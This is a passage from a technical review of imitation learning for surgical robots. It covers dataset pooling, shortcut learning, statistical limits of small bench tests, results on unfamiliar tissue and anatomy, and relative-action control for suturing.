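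*Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) concludes that participants' performance in the dataset is unrelated to their hours of training. That seems too strong, given that novices did clearly worse at knot-tying. With only two experts, one person's bad day can also shift the group's average a lot. Still, the ratings are a reason not to use job titles or logged hours to measure demonstration quality.

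The same recordings show how differently people reach the same result. While suturing, the experts made about 15 separate left-hand movements per trial, the novices 40 and the intermediates 63. Yet the intermediates were the fastest and had the highest ratings. Some classifiers can sort JIGSAWS trials into the three experience groups with 100% accuracy, according to Hendricks and colleagues, even though the groups' ratings overlap heavily. The usual test trains a classifier on all but one of each operator's attempts, then tests it on the attempts left out. The data include two experts, so a classifier might succeed by recognising those two people's habits.

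Surgeons differ more on longer tasks. *Temporal clustering of surgical activities in robot-assisted surgery* reports on nine practising surgeons, all new to robots, who did the same exercises on a pig. They took 33 minutes on average to dissect a ligament, with a standard deviation of 18 minutes. A running suture took them about 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. Pooling their sutures is therefore likely to give a policy fairly consistent examples, but their dissections may have little in common except the result.

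### Two ways past a vessel

Consistency matters because behaviour cloning fits one rule to all the demonstrations. Suppose an instrument must get past a small blood vessel, and one surgeon always passes 4 mm to its left while another always passes 4 mm to its right. Both paths are safe. The pool contains equal numbers of each, and the images beforehand look the same, so the policy's input doesn't show which surgeon gave the demonstration.

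Put the vessel at 0, so that the recorded positions are $-4$ and $+4$. If training penalises squared error, a policy that aims at position $a$ has an average penalty of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-4)^2 = a^2 + 16.$$

This is smallest at the vessel, $a = 0$, where it equals 16, compared with 32 on either surgeon's path. A larger pool with the same split does not help. If 60% of the demonstrations go left, the best aim moves only 0.8 mm left of centre, which would still hit a vessel 2 mm wide.

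With absolute error, by contrast, a 60:40 split gives an average penalty of 3.2 on the left path, 4 at the vessel and 4.8 on the right path, so the policy learns the majority's path. That is safe here, but the policy loses the minority's technique entirely. With an exact 50:50 split, every position from one path to the other has an average penalty of 4, so training does not steer the policy away from the vessel.

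A generative policy, such as a diffusion policy, learns how likely each movement is and then samples one. Trained on the 60:40 data, it would pass on the left in about 60% of attempts and on the right in the rest, instead of averaging the two paths. The robot may hesitate at first because the policy samples each chunk of movement separately. This should stop once the instrument is clearly on one side, because the images then resemble only one surgeon's recordings.

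But a policy that samples from the pooled demonstrations chooses actions according to how often surgeons took them, regardless of how well they worked. If one surgeon in ten usually leaves only half a millimetre of clearance, a policy that copies the pool faithfully will do the same about a tenth of the time. Similarly, language-model agents predict a probability for each possible next action, so they never click halfway between two buttons, but they will reproduce a careless clerk's shortcut about as often as it appears in the training records.

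Engineers can design a model to handle some data sources separately. GR00T-H has a separate output layer for each robot configuration, because cables stretch and wear differently on different machines and a shared layer would blend those differences. Nelson and colleagues describe no equivalent for individual surgeons.

### When the camera angle gives away the task

In a real pool, the images often reveal where a demonstration came from, because each hospital has its own camera, lighting and robot. If the surgeon who passes on the left works at one hospital and the surgeon who passes on the right works at another, a policy can avoid the conflict by learning to go left in images that look like the first hospital's. This keeps its training error low but makes its choice of path depend on the camera.

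Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this problem in robots that handle everyday objects. They examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recordings from many laboratories. Recordings from the same laboratory closely resembled one another, and their image features hardly overlapped with those from other laboratories. In ordinary photograph collections, image features from different datasets overlap extensively.

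A pool like this lets a model infer the task from irrelevant details. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task that one laboratory had recorded. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in another laboratory's data. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, since the robots carried out a recognisable task other than the one instructed. In training, following the instruction had led to the same movements as doing what usually happens in that kind of scene.

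The paper also gives a formula for the strength of the false link. Let $u$ be something that ought to determine the action, such as the target object, and $v$ something that ought not to, such as the viewpoint. Take two equally large datasets that share no values of either, and assume that $u$ and $v$ are unrelated within each dataset. The normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 when $u$ and $v$ are independent to 1 when each determines the other, is then

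$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of targets and of viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one target and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common targets and four equally common viewpoints, then $C = 8$ and the value drops to a third.

This kind of variety weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. The mutual information before normalisation stays at one bit however large $C$ is, because the dataset an image belongs to can still be identified from the viewpoint. Partial overlap between the datasets tends to weaken the link between viewpoint and target, and the link disappears once either the targets or the viewpoints occur in the same proportions in both datasets.

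Experiments on a real robot arm support this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained policy, $\pi_0$, on two sets of demonstrations. One set always paired camera viewpoint A with one object and instruction, and the other paired viewpoint B with a different object and instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often performed the task that had been paired with the viewpoint in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75%, and the policy stopped performing the wrong task, even though the training data still showed each of the first two objects from only one viewpoint. Generating artificial views of the existing scenes instead gave 55% success.

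More variety can also make a policy generalize worse. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One policy's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

These were small experiments with household objects, and Xing and colleagues did not determine which shortcuts a policy learns from a pool as large as Open X-Embodiment. But parts of Open-H have the same structure. All of its prostate removals and hernia repairs were recorded on the Versius, so the pool can't be used to separate how surgeons remove a prostate from how a Versius recording looks. For peg transfer, a training exercise in which the operator moves small blocks between pegs, several laboratories recorded the same task on different robots. Those recordings connect the data from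 different robots, much as the third object connected the data in Xing and colleagues' experiments.

ImitateCholec's task names identify the tubes by position. The operator clips and cuts "the left tube", typically the cystic duct, and then "the right tube", typically the artery. A policy that has learned to tell the tubes apart only by position would go wrong if they crossed or if a third structure lay beside them.

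### What never gets recorded

Hansen and colleagues excluded organs in which the pig's cystic artery crossed the duct or there were abnormal branches, because their sequence of 17 tasks assumes two tubes that can be separated. This removed about 10% of the tissue. Without the exclusion, the recordings would probably have included some of these anomalies. If one organ in ten has one, 34 unselected organs would be expected to include three or four, with only about a 3% chance of including none.

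For rarer variants, chance alone can leave a gap. Suppose a variant occurs in 1% of patients and a team records 30 operations without selecting them. The probability that at least one patient has the variant is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26.$$

About three-quarters of such collections would contain no example of the variant. The chance of two or more examples, the minimum for seeing how the variant itself varies, is under 4%. A team would have to record 299 patients to have a 95% chance of at least one example.

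How much anatomical variation a pool captures depends on the number of patients or organs recorded. Recording one gallbladder 540 times teaches a policy a lot about reaching a clip position from slightly different starting points, but nothing about other people's arteries. Total hours can also give a misleading impression of how many patients are covered. Open-H contains 172 hours of gallbladder removal, but 53 of those are a single simulated retraction task, and only 79 hours come from operations on patients. If each of those operations took an hour, the pool would cover 79 patients and have about a 55% chance of including the variant found in 1% of patients. If they took two hours each, the chance would be about 33%.

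Failures are another gap in the recordings. Nelson and colleagues state that Open-H consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Its two sets labelled as failures, one of simulated gallbladder surgery and one of tissue retraction on a bench, together last less than an hour. The operations on patients probably contain unlabelled slips and bleeding. ImitateCholec has more than 5,000 recovery demonstrations, over a quarter of its total, but they show how to correct a poor approach, not what to do about a torn duct or a clip that has come off.

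Adding failed attempts to the data could teach a behaviour-cloned policy to repeat them, because it copies whatever it is trained on. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues deliberately kept failed attempts, but they were training a simulator, which has to predict what happens after bad movements as well as good ones. To train a policy, the failures would need to be labelled or to end with the operator correcting the mistake.

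Demonstrations also seldom include the reasons for a choice. Nelson and colleagues note that in the clinical recordings, these reasons can lie in the patient's history or the surgeon's preferences. They released labels for about 205 hours of these operations, covering the phase of surgery and in some cases the type of gesture. A model produced most of the labels, and it identified the phase of a gallbladder removal correctly about 65% of the time. Even a correct label identifies only what the surgeon was doing. Five of the bench datasets include eye tracking, which at least shows where the operator was looking before acting.

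A developer also cannot easily favour the demonstrations that turned out well for the patient. According to *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, surgical datasets record images, actions and outcomes separately, and no benchmark follows all three through one operation. A smooth dissection that led to a bile leak three days later would therefore look like a good example.

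### The arguments for and against pooling

The best argument for pooling is that no single surgeon can record enough patients. A hospital that records 30 cases would probably miss a variant found in 1% of patients. Ten such hospitals would have 300 cases and a 95% chance of recording it at least once. Pooled recordings also include worn instruments, replacement cameras and different lighting without anyone planning for them. Operators who start from different positions and correct in different ways supply some of the variation around the usual path that behavioral cloning needs in theory.

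There is evidence that policies can benefit from pooled data. Nelson and colleagues cite a result from everyday robotics in which adding other robots' data to a model's training raised its success rate by about 50% on tasks designed to test emergent skills. Their own model, GR00T-H, outperformed the model it started from when tested on three surgical robots. It also learned suturing tasks from a third of the usual number of demonstrations, although its pooled training data already included recordings from the same suturing benchmark.

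The argument against pooling is that much of the data may not be relevant to the task at hand. In earlier tests on that benchmark, general-purpose models trained on large pools of everyday tasks did worse than a small ACT policy trained only on the benchmark's own recordings, which total about six hours. Combining sources also creates conflicts between techniques and links between tasks and cameras that a single careful collection can avoid. Xing and colleagues conclude that adding more data with the same fragmented structure can harm generalisation. They note that developers of some leading robot models have moved away from open pools, or use only a filtered part of them, and instead record data in which they deliberately fix some factors and vary others. A large total may also give false reassurance, because 780 hours of recordings may include only a few minutes that are relevant.

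The evidence so far favours pooling for changes in appearance and equipment, where nearly every recording adds some variety whatever its purpose, but it is much weaker for anatomy. A pool includes an unusual duct only if a contributor encounters one and keeps the recording. A pool of several hundred patients would provide only one or two such examples, and none of these experiments tested whether a policy can learn a different sequence of cuts from so few. Developers could start by keeping the abnormal cases they now discard. If the ImitateCholec protocol had included and labelled abnormal organs, the dataset would have gained about four gallbladders with anatomy missing from its policies' training data, for little extra work.

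## Bench tests on unfamiliar tissue and anatomy

In bench tests, researchers can change the surface under a needle or the position of a duct and count how often the same policy succeeds before and after. They usually run about 20 trials per condition. The results leave little doubt that a new surface alone can cause a policy to fail, even if it works well on its training phantom. The evidence about unusual anatomy is much weaker, because the tests are small and rarely include the most unusual organs.

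### The same needle on a different surface

Chen and colleagues tested three policies on their needle task, using the practice pad, pig tissue and chicken breast with fake blood. One policy was an ACT network, and the other two were vision-language-action models: $\pi_0$, pretrained for general robot control, and GR00T-H, the model trained on Open-H. The table gives successes out of 20.

| Policy | Training data | Practice pad | Pig tissue | Chicken, fake blood |
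|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 500 pad demonstrations | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,000 pad demonstrations | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| ACT | 500 pad + 500 videos | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| ACT | Same, video motion set to zero | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| $\pi_0$ | 500 pad demonstrations | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| $\pi_0$ | 1,000 pad demonstrations | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 500 pad + 500 videos | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| $\pi_0$ | Same, video motion set to zero | 10 | 2 | 3 |
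| GR00T-H | 500 pad demonstrations | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | 1,000 pad demonstrations | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | 500 pad + 500 videos | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| GR00T-H | Same, video motion set to zero | 17 | 7 | 4 |

After training on 500 pad demonstrations, ACT picked up the needle in 17 of 20 trials on the pad and 1 of 20 on pig tissue. With 1,000 demonstrations, it succeeded in 19 trials on the pad and none on tissue. The other two policies also did no better on tissue with the larger set. Chen and colleagues suggest that extra demonstrations on a phantom such as the pad may fit a policy more closely to that phantom.

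GR00T-H managed 8 of 20 on pig tissue without any videos. Pig tissue was probably less new to it than to ACT, since Open-H includes ex vivo recordings.

The videos came mostly from published collections of da Vinci surgery. They show real tissue but contain no record of how the instruments moved, so Chen and colleagues estimated the movements. Their software draws a computer model of the instrument over each frame and moves it until it matches the picture. When they checked the method against recordings with known positions, the estimates were off by an average of 6.3 mm for the needle driver and 9.5 mm for the scissors. Those errors are large for this kind of work, but the policy learns from the change between frames, so an error that stays constant through a clip cancels out.

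The videos also lack the view from the camera mounted on the instrument. The researchers substituted a learned placeholder for it, and hid the real view in a quarter of the pad examples so that the policies would not depend on it too heavily.

Adding 500 videos raised ACT's score on pig tissue from 1 to 10 without lowering its score on the pad. The quantity of data does not explain the gain, because the policy trained on 1,000 pad demonstrations, the same total number of recordings, scored 0 on pig tissue. To test whether images of real tissue were enough, the researchers trained further versions on the same videos with every motion label set to zero. Averaged over the three policies and the two kinds of tissue, these versions scored 2.5 percentage points higher than those trained on the pad alone. With the estimated movements as labels, the improvement was 16.7 points.

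Chen and colleagues conclude that the estimated movements are useful in themselves. They probably are, but the control handicaps its policies more than it seems to. Half of each training batch came from the videos, and labeling those images with zero movement trained the policies to stay still when they saw real tissue. A fairer test would let the policies learn from the video images without training them to predict movement.

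The videos also helped most on tissue that resembled them. Across the three policies, successes rose from 11 to 25 out of 60 on pig tissue, which Chen and colleagues describe as visually similar to the videos. On chicken, which resembles neither set of training data, successes rose from 6 to 12. Part of the gain on pig tissue therefore came from training on similar-looking tissue.

Another experiment supports Chen and colleagues' view that the phantom-trained policies failed on tissue because they misjudged the target's position and depth. The researchers used a separate network to find the needle in the first image, then gave its position and direction to the policy. With this hint, the video-trained ACT improved from 10 to 13 on pig tissue and from 4 to 8 on chicken. The hint located the needle only in the flat image, so the policy still had to estimate depth.

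### Reaching too far, or not reaching at all

The unfamiliar part of a scene can be the background rather than the tissue. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied suture following, in which an assistant catches the loose thread after each stitch and holds it taut. One operator recorded 160 demonstrations with a low-cost robot arm and a silicone pad on a blue surgical drape. The researchers then removed the drape, so the tabletop, instruments and laboratory clutter around the pad were visible to the cameras. The thread and the correct way to grasp it stayed the same.

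They tested each of four policies 20 times with the drape and 20 times without it. They sorted failures into three types. In a lateral error, the gripper passes to one side of the thread. In a depth error, it stops short or goes too far. In a task breakdown, the arm makes no coherent attempt. It fails to start, wanders off or repeats the same motion.

| Policy | Successes with drape | Successes without drape | Main failure without drape |
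|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10 | 2 | Depth error (14 trials) |
| Diffusion policy | 13 | 2 | Task breakdown (18 trials) |
| SmolVLA | 13 | 8 | Depth error (11 trials) |
| $\pi_0$ | 15 | 10 | Depth error (8 trials) |

ACT and the diffusion policy ended with the same score but failed very differently. ACT still reached for the thread but misjudged the distance. Wang and colleagues suggest it may have learned to judge depth from the background. The diffusion policy stopped doing the task. A surgeon would notice this at once, whereas a depth error can look like a normal approach until the last few millimetres.

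Even with the drape in place, every policy made depth errors in 20% to 35% of trials, and more demonstrations did not eliminate them. Without the side camera, the rate rose to between 40% and 65%. The policies seem to have lacked information about distance, which no number of recordings from the same cameras would supply.

$\pi_0$ and SmolVLA, a much smaller vision-language-action model, held up better than the other two. Wang and colleagues froze the part of each model that was pretrained on images and text, and trained only the rest. They argue that this pretraining makes a policy more robust to background changes. It does not seem to protect policies in general, because $\pi_0$ did worst overall in Chen and colleagues' needle test.

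### What 20 trials can distinguish

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two conditions with the same true success rate would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For ACT's scores of 1 and 10 on pig tissue, that probability is about 0.3%, so the videos almost certainly helped. For its scores of 17 and 19 on the pad, the probability is about 60%, so the extra 500 pad demonstrations may have made no difference there.

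If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials under one condition, it must succeed in at least 17 or at most 3 of 20 trials under another for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ten successes in 20 trials are compatible with any true success rate from about 30% to 70%. Researchers would need about 90 trials per condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%.

Removing the drape clearly worsened the performance of ACT and the diffusion policy. The effect on SmolVLA and $\pi_0$ is less certain. Each succeeded in five fewer trials without the drape, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time. Without the drape, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 10 trials and ACT in 2, a statistically significant difference.

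Splitting the trials into smaller groups makes the results less certain. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) describes a policy that steers an endoscope to bring a target outside the camera's view into the centre of the picture. It succeeded in 27 of 36 trials on the phantom used in training, 19 and 20 of 36 on two unfamiliar phantoms, and 15 of 36 on ex vivo tissue. The fall from 27 to 15 is very unlikely to be chance, so it is good evidence that tissue is harder than the training phantom. But in dim, wet scenes the policy succeeded in 3 of 9 trials on each unfamiliar phantom, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 65%. Groups this small give little evidence about which lighting is worst.

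Small tests can also miss rare but serious errors. A policy that cuts the wrong tube in 5% of cases would have a 36% chance of making no such cut in 20 trials. And 20 trials may cover far fewer than 20 anatomies. Chen and colleagues moved the tissue and changed the robot's starting position between rounds, which varies the approach even when the organ stays the same. They tested every policy on each arrangement before changing it, so that no policy got an easier set of trials.

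### When the tubes are in unfamiliar places

To test unfamiliar anatomy, Chen and colleagues trained the same three policies to cut a clipped tube beside the gallbladder, using 700 demonstrations on a phantom and, for some versions, the 700 ImitateCholec videos. They counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the cutting motion on the correct tissue without harming anything else. In the normal specimens, as in the videos, the cystic duct was on the left of the picture. In the abnormal ones, either the duct and the artery had swapped places or tissue still partly covered them.

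ACT trained only on the phantom succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on the phantom, 3 of 20 on normal tissue and 3 of 20 on abnormal tissue. When the videos were added to its training, it succeeded in 17, 14 and 10. The phantom-only version evidently did so poorly on real tissue that abnormal anatomy could hardly lower its score further.

The videos almost certainly helped on normal tissue and probably helped on abnormal tissue, where a gap as large as 3 against 10 would occur about 4% of the time if the videos had no effect. All three policies improved on both, and their combined successes rose from 7 to 32 out of 60 on normal tissue and from 10 to 24 out of 60 on abnormal tissue. Recordings of ordinary gallbladders can therefore help a policy with unusual ones, presumably because the tissue and instruments look alike in both.

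Abnormal anatomy may well make the task harder, but this experiment is too small to measure by how much. If the true success rate were the same in both conditions, a gap as large as ACT's 14 successes against 10 would still appear about a third of the time. The difference between the combined scores for the three policies, 32 and 24 out of 60, could also be due to chance.

The test with the duct and artery swapped was also easier than it sounds, because someone had already placed three clips on the tube to be cut. The policy could succeed by finding the clips, without being able to tell a duct from an artery. In an operation, the tubes must be identified before they are clipped, and confusing them is the mistake surgeons most need to avoid.

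Chen and colleagues give one combined score for both kinds of abnormal specimen, so it is hard to tell what the policies had learned. Suppose that half the 20 trials involved swapped tubes and that the clips were always on the duct. A policy that had learned to cut the tube on the left, which would be goal misgeneralisation, would fail all ten of those trials but might pass the other ten, for a score of 10. A policy that looked for the clips but misjudged the depth half the time could also score 10, without any goal misgeneralisation.

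The policies approached the wrong tube less often after the researchers added videos. The policies may have become better at finding the clips, or they may have picked up a habit of going left, which would also reduce wrong approaches on normal tissue. Scoring the swapped specimens separately would be a simple way to tell these explanations apart.

### Eight gallbladders out of eight

The best-known bench result, from *SRT-H*, is on a longer task, the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal. The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training. It paused while people loaded clips and changed instruments, but nobody corrected its movements.

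The system learned from the roughly 18,000 ImitateCholec demonstrations and has two parts. A high-level policy issues instructions in words based on the scene, and a low-level policy turns them into movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the work, the high-level policy processes the five most recent endoscope images every three seconds. It outputs the next step in the operation, a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting, and a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the name of the step if it is off. It then uses that input and images from the endoscope and instrument cameras to generate about two seconds of movement.

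The researchers stored the recovery demonstrations separately from the normal ones and turned the flag on whenever they trained on the recovery set. The low-level policy therefore learned to associate corrective instructions with the movements that fix a bad position. In one published example, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once and the high-level policy redirects it to one. In others, an instrument overshoots the target or fails to grasp the gallbladder, and the robot tries again.

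ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. This makes the experiment good evidence about self-induced shift, because the robot regularly got into poor positions and recovered often enough to finish every procedure. Without the ability to recover, it would have had to complete all 17 steps without any of those mistakes.

The high-level policy predicted the next step with 97% accuracy, the flag with 95% and the type of correction with 70%. It issues a new instruction every three seconds, so if the 95% figure held during an operation, about one flag a minute would be wrong. The robot can tolerate these errors as long as a wrong instruction does no permanent harm before the next one arrives.

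*SRT-H* also compares the full system with four reduced versions: one without corrective instructions, one without instrument cameras, one with a single policy in place of the two levels, and one without extra training of the high-level policy on situations that arose while the robot was running, a step related to DAgger. The researchers compared success, duration and recovery from poor positions, and concluded that the two-level design makes recovery easier. The comparison tests how the system handles its own errors on ordinary organs, so it has little bearing on unfamiliar anatomy.

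Eight successes in eight attempts also leave a wide range of possible success rates. If the true rate were 63%, the chance of eight successes in a row would be

$$0.63^8 \approx 0.025,$$

or about 1 in 40, which puts 63% at the lower end of the usual 95% interval. A robot that completed each of the 17 steps 97.3% of the time would finish the whole phase at about that rate. To raise the lower end of the interval to 99%, the robot would need 368 successes in a row. These figures treat the eight organs as a random sample of the organs the robot would later meet, which is a generous assumption.

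The test organs were new to the robot but probably not very different from the training organs. Hansen and colleagues had excluded the one organ in ten with crossed tubes or abnormal branches from the training data, and the eight test organs must have had two separable tubes for the robot's sequence of steps to work. Even without screening, there would be about a 43% chance that none of the eight had such an anomaly. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about the cases that Hansen and colleagues left out.

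Preparation made the organs more alike. Before the training recordings, people dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. A third robotic arm held the gallbladder almost upright, and a rack supported the tissue from below. On the operators' display, a line marked where the tubes should be, and boxes marked the starting positions of the instruments. This setup makes it easier to record consistent demonstrations, but it also narrows the range of scenes that a policy can learn from.

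Some of the variety was accidental. On the first few organs, the instrument cameras sat closer to the tip than intended, and on one organ a camera was upside down. Hansen and colleagues treat these as faults to correct with software. Training on such data might also help a policy cope with a badly mounted camera, though nobody seems to have tested that.

The only deliberate change of appearance in the published videos is red dye, which the researchers used to imitate blood. They report that the robot still performed well, although its training data contained nothing similar. This is encouraging, given how badly ACT did on chicken with fake blood, but they present it as a demonstration and give no success rate. Dye also changes only the colour of the scene, whereas real blood keeps flowing, collects and hides the tubes. Ex vivo organs do not bleed or move with breathing as live animals do.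 In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a policy completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits.

The experiment supports the claim that the robot can complete a procedure on a familiar kind of anatomy and correct its movements along the way. This is narrower than the comparison made by Axel Krieger, a Johns Hopkins roboticist who worked on the system. According to The Robot Report, he likened it to teaching a robot "to navigate any road, in any condition". The robot can choose from 18 kinds of corrective movement, but no movement of the gripper would identify which of three tubes is the duct.

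### When a surgeon points out the target

Another approach is to let a person make the difficult choice of where to grasp. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in Dresden to assist with bowel surgery. The surgeon points at a section of bowel with an instrument. The robot grasps it, holds it until the surgeon has grasped the other end, then pulls it straight and keeps it under tension. The policies learned from 120 demonstrations on a phantom and used only stereo endoscope images as input.

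The researchers compared an ordinary ACT policy with a version that divides the task into phases. This version has five sets of output layers, or experts, one each for waiting, approaching and grasping, holding, pulling, and maintaining tension. A classifier estimates the current phase from the images. If it gives phase $h$ a probability $\pi_h$, and the expert for that phase proposes a movement $\mu_h$, the robot carries out the weighted average

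$$\hat a = \sum_{h=1}^{5} \pi_h\,\mu_h.$$

The classifier learns from phase labels that software derives from the recorded gripper state and instrument movement. If it assigns a high probability to one phase, a single expert controls the robot. Otherwise, the robot blends movements from several experts.

Under familiar conditions, ACT succeeded in 10 of 20 trials and the phase-structured version in 17. The researchers then ran five trials of each policy under each of four changes: a section of bowel that the surgeon had never indicated in training, dimmer light, artificial fat covering part of the scene, and a slightly moved camera. ACT succeeded in 6 of these 20 trials and the phase-structured version in 13. Three people with medical training judged each result by majority vote from the final image, without knowing which policy had produced it.

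The phase-structured policy did better than the other policy in both settings, although its lead under the changed conditions just misses significance at the 5% level. Both policies had four fewer successes under the changed conditions, and neither drop is large enough to rule out chance. The phases seem to have made the robot better at the task in general. Mazza and colleagues describe the phase-structured policy as more robust, but there is no clear sign that the phases made the robot less sensitive to change. Five trials for each kind of change are also too few to show which did the most harm.

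ACT reached the bowel in 16 trials and grasped it in 13 both before and after the changes, but successful retractions fell from 12 to 6. ACT tended to take a shallow grip, which let the tissue slip when the robot pulled. Checking only whether the robot reached and grasped the tissue would have shown no effect from the new conditions.

The phase-structured policy also worked on real tissue, succeeding in 12 of 15 trials on ex vivo pig bowel without further training. In two of the three failures, the robot grasped two loops of bowel at once but still completed the retraction smoothly.

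This is a far better result than the needle policies achieved when they moved from phantom to pig tissue, but the policies and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and a loop of bowel is an easier target than a needle. The surgeon's help probably also contributed, because a metal instrument looks much the same against rubber as against real bowel, so the most important cue changed little with the tissue. The researchers masked parts of the policy's internal image features to see which ones affected its movements. Once the surgeon had pointed, the area around the surgeon's target mattered most.

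More varied recordings helped the policy handle changes of camera position. After the researchers added 50 demonstrations from randomly chosen camera angles and retrained it, it succeeded in 18 of 22 trials from angles it had not seen. Increasing the number of demonstrations helped the phase-structured policy much more than ACT. Both succeeded 45% of the time with 30 demonstrations, but with 120 the phase-structured policy reached 85%, while ACT had hardly improved.

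The large pretrained models, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ (a successor to $\pi_0$), completed none of their 20 trials even under familiar conditions. SmolVLA made erratic and dangerous movements, and $\pi_{0.5}$ often began to pull before it had grasped the bowel. Mazza and colleagues attribute the failures to the small number of demonstrations relative to the size of the models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got good results from SmolVLA and $\pi_0$ with only 160 demonstrations. Wang's task was a single reach and grasp, and the models received the arm's joint positions and images from two cameras. The Dresden models had to carry out five phases and received zeros in place of the joint positions. Given these two results, one task is not enough to rank types of policy.

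Wang and colleagues also tested their best policy, $\pi_0$, while a surgeon sewed a wound in a phantom. It followed the thread correctly for 23 of 25 stitches (92%), compared with 75% in the stricter test where nobody could help. The surgeon sometimes moved the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as they might for a human assistant, which made up for small depth errors without interrupting the work. In two of the five rounds, the gripper missed the last stitch by so much that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct it.

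## Suturing tests with worn instruments, new wounds and long sequences

Suturing is harder than picking up a needle because the robot has to place the needle to within a millimetre or two, using instruments whose behaviour changes as they wear. It also has to complete several steps in a row, each starting from wherever the last one left the needle and thread. In the two main studies of imitation-trained suturing, no policy completed a whole stitch on a silicone pad in more than 30% of trials.

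### Cables, wear and the position of the tip

The position sensors for a da Vinci instrument are usually at its motors, far from the cable-driven joints they monitor (Paradis, Hwang and colleagues, 2020, *Intermittent Visual Servoing*). Because the cables stretch and each motor has to take up slack when it reverses, one sensor reading can correspond to several tip positions, with an error of up to 6 mm.

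This error changes over an instrument's life. High-pressure, high-heat sterilisation degrades the instrument, and collisions during surgery can change how its cables behave. When Paradis and colleagues wrote, hospitals could use each instrument for only 10 operations, and surgeons sometimes swapped up to four instruments on one arm in quick succession. A policy trained with one instrument would therefore soon be controlling another.

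The arms that hold the instruments add a larger error. Before an operation, staff position each arm by hand using unpowered set-up joints, which have only crude sensors. In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) cite errors of up to 5 cm in the instrument tip position that the dVRK calculates from its joint readings.

### Relative movements instead of absolute positions

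Kim and colleagues found that the choice of output largely determines whether a policy can cope with such errors. Suppose the true tip position is $p_t$ and the robot's reading is $p_t + b$. A policy that outputs absolute positions learns to send the tip to a target reading of $p^* + b_{\text{train}}$. If the error has since become $b_{\text{test}}$, the tip ends up at

$$p^* + b_{\text{train}} - b_{\text{test}}.$$

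With an error of 2 mm to the left in training and 3 mm to the right in use, the tip lands 5 mm from the target. A policy that outputs relative movements learns the difference between two readings instead, and the error cancels:

$$(p_{t+1} + b) - (p_t + b) = p_{t+1} - p_t.$$

The researchers checked this on the dVRK by recording a figure-of-eight, moving the set-up joints and replaying the path from the same starting point. With absolute positions, the average tracking error rose from 0.6 mm to 1.9 mm in one arrangement of the arms and 2.8 mm in another. With relative movements, the error stayed below 1 mm.

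The effect on learned policies was much larger. One person had recorded 224 tissue lifts, 250 needle pickups with handover and 500 knots over several days. An ACT policy trained to output absolute positions failed every trial of every task, and often drove the instruments into the pad. An ACT policy trained to output relative movements lifted the tissue in all 10 trials and tied 18 of 20 knots.

Performance also depended on the frame of reference used for relative movements. When directions were defined relative to the instrument's own orientation, ACT handed over the needle in only 5 of 9 trials, because the gripper turns by about 90 degrees during the handover and the policy has to infer the gripper's orientation from the images. When the researchers defined displacements relative to the endoscope and only rotations relative to the instrument, ACT succeeded in all 9 trials.

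Relative movements cancel only errors that stay constant throughout a movement. If worn cables make the tip travel 5% less than commanded, a 20 mm movement ends 1 mm short. Errors from slack do not cancel either. The policy has to detect these errors in the next images and correct them, which requires a good view. Without the cameras mounted on the instruments, the same ACT policy tied only 4 of 20 knots.

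Later work has widely adopted this approach. *SurgiPose* uses the same combination of endoscope-based displacements and instrument-based rotations, and GR00T-H also predicts relative movements. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the relative movements but drops the instrument cameras, which would not fit through the narrow tube through which instruments enter the body. Its policy gets depth information from a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from the stereo endoscope. The suturing policies described below all rely on instrument cameras, so their scores may be higher than current hospital equipment would allow.

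### A benchmark for a complete stitch

In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned suturing into a standard test on the dVRK. The left gripper picks up a needle and passes it to the right, which drives it through both sides of a wound in a silicone pad. The robot then pulls the needle and thread through and ties a knot. The training set has 1,890 demonstrations, including 454 recovery demonstrations. For these, the researchers ran an early policy, noted its common failures, and recorded people correcting them.

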